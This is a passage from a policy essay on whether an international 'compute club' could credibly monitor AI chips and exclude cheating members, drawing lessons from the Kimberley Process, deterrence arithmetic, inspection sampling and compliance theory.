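The forum discussion was mainly about whether agreements based on compute could still work. The first commenter thought the news was really bad for such agreements, and another concluded that secret projects would be easier, so a pause in AI development could not last as long. Nesov was less pessimistic, noting that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models but not all, so the strongest might have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov also argued that what matters is how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. That is a fair reply for 2026, but it is less reassuring for a club over several years, because each improvement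 in algorithms lets a smaller hidden site do the same work.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits partly on "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. It tracks capability more directly than the number of chips does. But the developer measures it internally, so a club would need access to the model to check it. Kaplan also points out that it doesn't reflect later training, when models learn to write code or solve science problems.

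### How chips differ from diamonds

| | Rough diamonds | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | An estimated 700,000 small-scale miners in the Democratic Republic of Congo alone | A handful of companies |
| Identity | None, and traders mix stones from different places | A serial number and, on recent chips, a secret key |
| Moving them | A fortune fits in a pocket | A server with eight chips weighs over 100 kg |
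| Storing them | They keep in a safe for decades | They are useful only with power, and newer chips soon outdate them |
| Using them from abroad | Impossible | The owner can rent them out over the internet |

Chips are easier to monitor in every respect except the last, but renting could undo much of the advantage. A company in Malaysia could buy chips legally, install them where it said it would and rent them to a developer in an excluded country. The sales records would be accurate, the pings would come from Malaysia and an inspector would find every serial number. The chips would pass these checks much as a smuggled diamond with a genuine certificate passes the KP's, but nobody would have had to smuggle or forge anything.

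According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act, another of the bills Congress is putting into the defence package, is also aimed at Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. To enforce such a rule, officials would need to know who each data centre's customers really are. Most of that information comes from the companies that rent out the chips, and they lose business when they turn a customer away.

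A developer could also train a model on chips in a member state and send it to an excluded state without exporting any hardware, because a model is a set of numbers that anyone who has it can copy. Polished diamonds fall outside the KP's rules in a similar way.

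## How strong monitoring must be before exclusion is credible

Serial numbers and location checks can reveal that chips are missing, but a club still has to decide whether to cut the member off. Its threat of exclusion is credible if it passes three tests:

- Detection: the club is likely to catch a member that cheats.
- Accuracy: a member that the club accuses is likely to be guilty.
- Action: when the club proves a serious breach, it excludes the member soon enough to matter.

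The KP failed to detect noncompliance in Ghana because it lacked evidence, and failed to act on it in Zimbabwe despite having plenty of evidence. False accusations were rarely a problem because the KP accused so few members. A club with better monitoring tools would flag more suspected violations, so it would need to worry more about accuracy.

Four calculations show roughly how demanding the tests are. Their numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for a compute club.

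### How likely exclusion has to be

Exclusion deters a government from cheating if

q × r × L > G

where q is the chance that the club detects the cheating, r is the chance that detection leads to exclusion, L is what the government loses if excluded, and G is what it gains by cheating.

| Chance of detection (q) | Chance that exclusion follows (r) | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 6.25 times the gain |
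| 1.0 | 0.2 | 5 times the gain |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | About 1.4 times the gain |

If members act on only one in five proven breaches (r = 0.2), making detection perfect barely helps. Raising r to 0.9 helps far more, because r has more room to improve.

The relevant q is the chance of catching the method a cheat would choose. If location checks catch 95 per cent of smuggled chips but nobody checks who rents chips in foreign data centres, a developer who rents faces almost no risk of being caught.

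A club can also reduce G. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) concludes from a simple model of an AI race that an agreement is most stable when defecting first adds as little as possible to a country's chance of winning.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) works through a fuller example, in which two rival countries agree to pause the development of frontier AI. Each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an undetected breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. Undetected cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 over mutual restraint, but if its rival finds out in time, the outcome is worth 1.0 instead of 3.2, a loss of 2.2. A detection chance of 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent, is enough to deter cheating.

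That figure is low because the example sets r at 1, meaning the other country always restarts its own programme in response to a timely finding. If r were 0.2, even guaranteed detection would not be enough, since 0.2 × 2.2 is only 0.44.

Deterring a calculating government also takes less monitoring than stopping one that cheats anyway. With a 32 per cent chance of detection, a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country in the example would pay for. A club that could not survive a single successful breach would need much stronger monitoring than the deterrence formula gives.

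The longer a pause lasts, the more monitoring it needs, because companies go on installing chips and a secret project that starts later can catch up faster. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but less than 6 months if it cheated two years in. The country that is ahead therefore has less time to respond, and after about 19 months the monitoring needed to deter its rival costs more than the agreement is worth. If a country needs a month to restart its programme after a finding of cheating, that point comes about four months sooner, and a second month of delay brings it forward by about another four. These dates depend on values that Gan chose for the example, but slow decisions would weaken any agreement of this kind.

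### How often an accusation is true

Gan assumes that every finding is correct, but real monitors make mistakes. Suppose that 5 per cent of members cheat and that monitors flag 80 per cent of the cheats. The value of a flag then depends on how often they also flag honest members:

| Per 1,000 reviews of members | 5% false-alarm rate | 0.5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats flagged | 40 | 40 |
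| Honest members flagged | 47.5 | 4.75 |
| Share of flags that are right | 46% | 89% |

Even with a 5 per cent error rate, more than half of the accusations would be false, because honest members greatly outnumber cheats. Governments would not agree to automatic exclusion with that many false accusations.

The club could make far fewer false accusations, with only a small loss of deterrence, by requiring a second check before it accuses anyone. If that check had the same error rates as the first, including a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, about 93 per cent of members that failed both would be guilty. The chance of catching a cheat would fall from 80 to 64 per cent, and with r at 0.9, the loss needed to deter cheating would rise from 1.4 to 1.7 times the gain from it.

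But the two checks must be independent, unlike the KP's visits and statistics, which often drew on the same government.

A club also needs responses short of exclusion for when the evidence is ambiguous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists five, in rising order of severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the suspect data centre, and partial penalties. An honest member would have several chances to clear itself before it faced exclusion.

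Even a proven violation may not be the government's doing, because a cloud company's customer might have broken the rules without the company or the state knowing. The same paper proposes requiring companies and host governments to report violations that they could reasonably be expected to notice, so that a failure to report would be evidence of complicity. That evidence would be weak against a state with few trained inspectors, which might have missed the violation.

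### How much inspectors have to see

Suppose members have declared 200 data centres and 4 of them are breaking the rules. If inspectors visit 20 at random, the chance that they miss all four is

(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) = 65 per cent

So inspectors have a 35 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. To reach 90 per cent, they would have to visit 87 sites, nearly half the total. These figures assume that they recognise every violation at the sites they visit. If they recognise only 80 per cent, 87 visits give an 82 per cent chance.

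Repeating the 20 visits every year would give an 88 per cent chance of detection over five years if the violations lasted that long, but a developer can finish a large training run in 100 days. Inspectors would do better to make most visits to sites with suspicious records and choose the rest at random, so that no owner can count on avoiding inspection.

Sampling works only on declared sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight sets of proposals for controlling AI hardware and concluded that finding hidden sites is the part most likely to fail as the limits get lower. They cite a test in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. They estimate that 10 megawatts supports about 10,000 H100 chips, and they could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s in a state that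 actively hid its data centres.

Searching for smaller sites would also produce more false alarms. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide exceed 0.1 megawatts, so even a search with a 0.5 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 50 to 150 of them.

Small counting errors matter because the totals are large. If members own 10 million chips, an error of 1 per cent could hide 100,000. If those were H100s in one place, they could complete three training runs of 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days. Public records have much larger errors. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace most of the rest but would still leave about a million, or 5 per cent, unaccounted for.

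A club should therefore set its tolerance as a number of missing chips, much as nuclear inspectors use a "significant quantity" of plutonium. To notice the loss of 2,900 H100s, enough for a 100-day run of 10²⁵ operations, a club with 10 million chips would have to count them to within about 0.03 per cent. That accuracy is conceivable for chips with serial numbers, though it would be impossible for diamonds.

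### Do states need to be threatened?

The deterrence formula assumes that governments weigh the gains from cheating against the risks. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue instead for a "managerial" theory, in which states generally intend to keep their promises and most treaty violations happen because the rules are ambiguous, officials lack skills or money, or change takes time.

Their evidence includes the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of the members had fully reported their use of the chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the data, and sanctions would not have given them that expertise.

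The managerial approach responds to deliberate violations with persistent argument, which removes a government's excuses one by one until it must comply or openly defy the rules. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of its missile-defence treaty with the United States. The United States argued for years but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

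Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them. They compare this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes despite rehearsing less, because it has switched to easier music. A "deep" agreement requires states to behave very differently from how they otherwise would, so it gives them more reason to cheat and needs heavier punishment. In their model of a trade agreement, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent tariff cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

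Hathaway and Shapiro's *Outcasting* (2011) examines how international law can punish lawbreakers without a police force. Outcasting means denying a lawbreaker the benefits of cooperation, as the KP does when it stops a member's diamond trade. They acknowledge that outcasting does little to a state that is already isolated, such as Myanmar, and that it fails when violations are hard to detect.

Both sides of the dispute use oil tankers as evidence. A 1954 treaty limited how much oily water tankers could discharge at sea, where almost nobody could check, and many crews ignored it. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see in port, and nearly all owners complied even though the tanks were expensive. Chayes and Chayes attribute the improvement to the new rule being easier to monitor. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship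 without the right certificate, at a cost to the operator of about $20,000 a day.

The two explanations depend on each other, because the power to detain ships would have achieved little while nobody could prove which ship had spilled the oil. Inspections would also have achieved less without a penalty for failing them. A compute club should likewise prefer rules about things inspectors can check directly, such as the number of chips in a building, to rules about what a developer intended.

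The KP's record supports both theories. Ghana accepted help and tightened its controls, as the managerial theory predicts, although it also faced possible suspension. Venezuela made concessions when other members were considering expelling it, then stopped reporting again once that threat had passed.

Enforcement theory fits the most serious violations of a compute agreement better than managerial theory does. Governments would be giving up something they might badly want, so the agreement would be deep by Downs and colleagues' definition. Managerial theory fits smaller problems better, such as late paperwork from a small member that probably needs help more than a penalty.

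An excluded member would also keep the chips it already had. Hathaway and Shapiro observe that outcasting is strongest when the other members can withdraw the benefits by themselves. A club could stop future sales at once, but existing chips would keep working until they wore out or became obsolete, so a member could stockpile chips before it cheated. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses chips that would slow themselves down without regular proof of compliance. Such chips would make exclusion effective immediately, but according to the paper, the security features they depend on are not yet reliable.

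### A minimum package

To pass all three tests, a club would need at least seven things that the KP lacked or used only in emergencies:

| Requirement | Test it mainly serves | Kimberley failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent counts | Detection and accuracy | Tanzania's reported production matched its exports to the cent, probably because officials copied the figures |
| Access without a fresh invitation | Detection | Venezuela kept reviewers out for years |
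| A search for undeclared sites | Detection | In the Central African Republic, monitors saw only the parcels that dealers submitted |
| Deadlines | Action | The KP took 15 months after visiting Guinea to act on its implausible exports |
| Consequences for missing reports | Detection and action | Venezuela stopped reporting and kept its seat |
| Published findings | Action | The public learned what reviewers saw at Marange only through a leak |
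| A decision rule the accused can't block | Action | Zimbabwe and its allies could veto its suspension |

Inspectors would check the chip counts by reading serial numbers themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also suggests comparing a data centre's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. Unexplained consumption could reveal undeclared chips, though an owner could hide some by leaving declared ones idle.

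The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have members accept continuous on-site checks when they joined. If inspectors could not establish that chips were complying, the owner would have to switch them off. Under the KP's rules, uncertainty about compliance usually let trade continue.

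A less drastic rule would stop sales of new chips to a member whose report was 60 days late and restart them when the report arrived. The club could offer technical help before the deadline, which would address the managerial theorists' concern about states that can't comply.

The search for undeclared sites is the weakest part of the package. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 possible mechanisms for checking limits on AI research, including a separate group for covert projects, but listing more mechanisms won't by itself make small sites detectable. With current methods, a club could credibly threaten exclusion over missing declared chips or a very large secret data centre. The threat would be much less credible for a hidden site of a few thousand chips.

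World trade law offers a model for the decision rule. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could block the judges' report, and members used authorised sanctions only once. As Downs and colleagues describe, the World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed the rule in the 1990s, so that a report takes effect unless every member, including the country that won the case, agrees to reject it.

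A compute club could adopt the same rule for findings by an expert panel, with a fixed period for appeal. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that a hearing before outcasting lets tempers cool and helps keep retaliation from destroying the cooperation it is meant to protect. But the club would also have to prevent a member from blocking appointments to the appeal panel. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which from late 2019 had too few judges to hear cases, so a losing government could stall a ruling by appealing.

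### Objections to stronger monitoring

Secrecy is a more serious problem for AI than it was for diamonds. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to verify an agreement can endanger a state. A detailed map of data centres would help an enemy choose targets, and access to the chips could help a spy steal a model.

Inspectors can limit what they learn. In principle, a secure chip could run an agreed test on a secret model and report only whether it passed. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken similar security features. For now, secrecy is a stronger objection to examining what chips do than to counting them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would allow different checks at sites that matter to national security, but a country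 could use any exemption to hide a violation.

Many governments would also object that inspections infringe their sovereignty. Hathaway and Shapiro reply convincingly that states write these rules themselves and merely stop cooperating with a state that breaks them. A government could still refuse inspectors, but it would give up the benefits of membership. This reply is less convincing if the club controls nearly all advanced chips, because a country with no other supplier has little choice but to join. The supplier states could make the arrangement fairer by accepting the same inspections at home.

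The financial cost looks manageable. If an inspection cost $1 million, the 87 visits in the sampling example would cost $87 million. That is about 0.02 per cent of the $400 billion that 10 million chips would be worth at $40,000 each. Interruptions to customers and the risk of leaks might burden members more than the inspectors' salaries. In Gan's example, the agreement is no longer worth signing if the cost of monitoring doubles.

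Some members are too important to exclude, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Hathaway and Shapiro explain that the more a state contributes to a group, the more the others lose by excluding it. Antigua, for example, won a WTO case against the United States over internet gambling and was allowed to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. By 2011 it had not done so, probably in part because more than half of its imports came from the United States. A compute club would have the same trouble excluding the Netherlands, because chip factories depend on the Dutch company ASML.

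Smaller penalties can help, because members are more likely to impose them. Suppose an important member that breaks the rules has a 0.8 chance of being detected. If exclusion would mean a loss of five times what the member gained, but the others would exclude it only one time in ten, its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 times the gain, which is too little to deter it. If a fine or partial suspension would mean a loss of 1.5 times the gain, and the others would impose it nine times in ten, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.08 times the gain, which is enough.

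Partial penalties might restrain the Netherlands, but probably not the United States or China if either expected a decisive advantage from cheating. In Gan's example, each rival refrains from cheating because the other would respond by resuming its own AI programme. That threat may be credible, but carrying it out would end the agreement.
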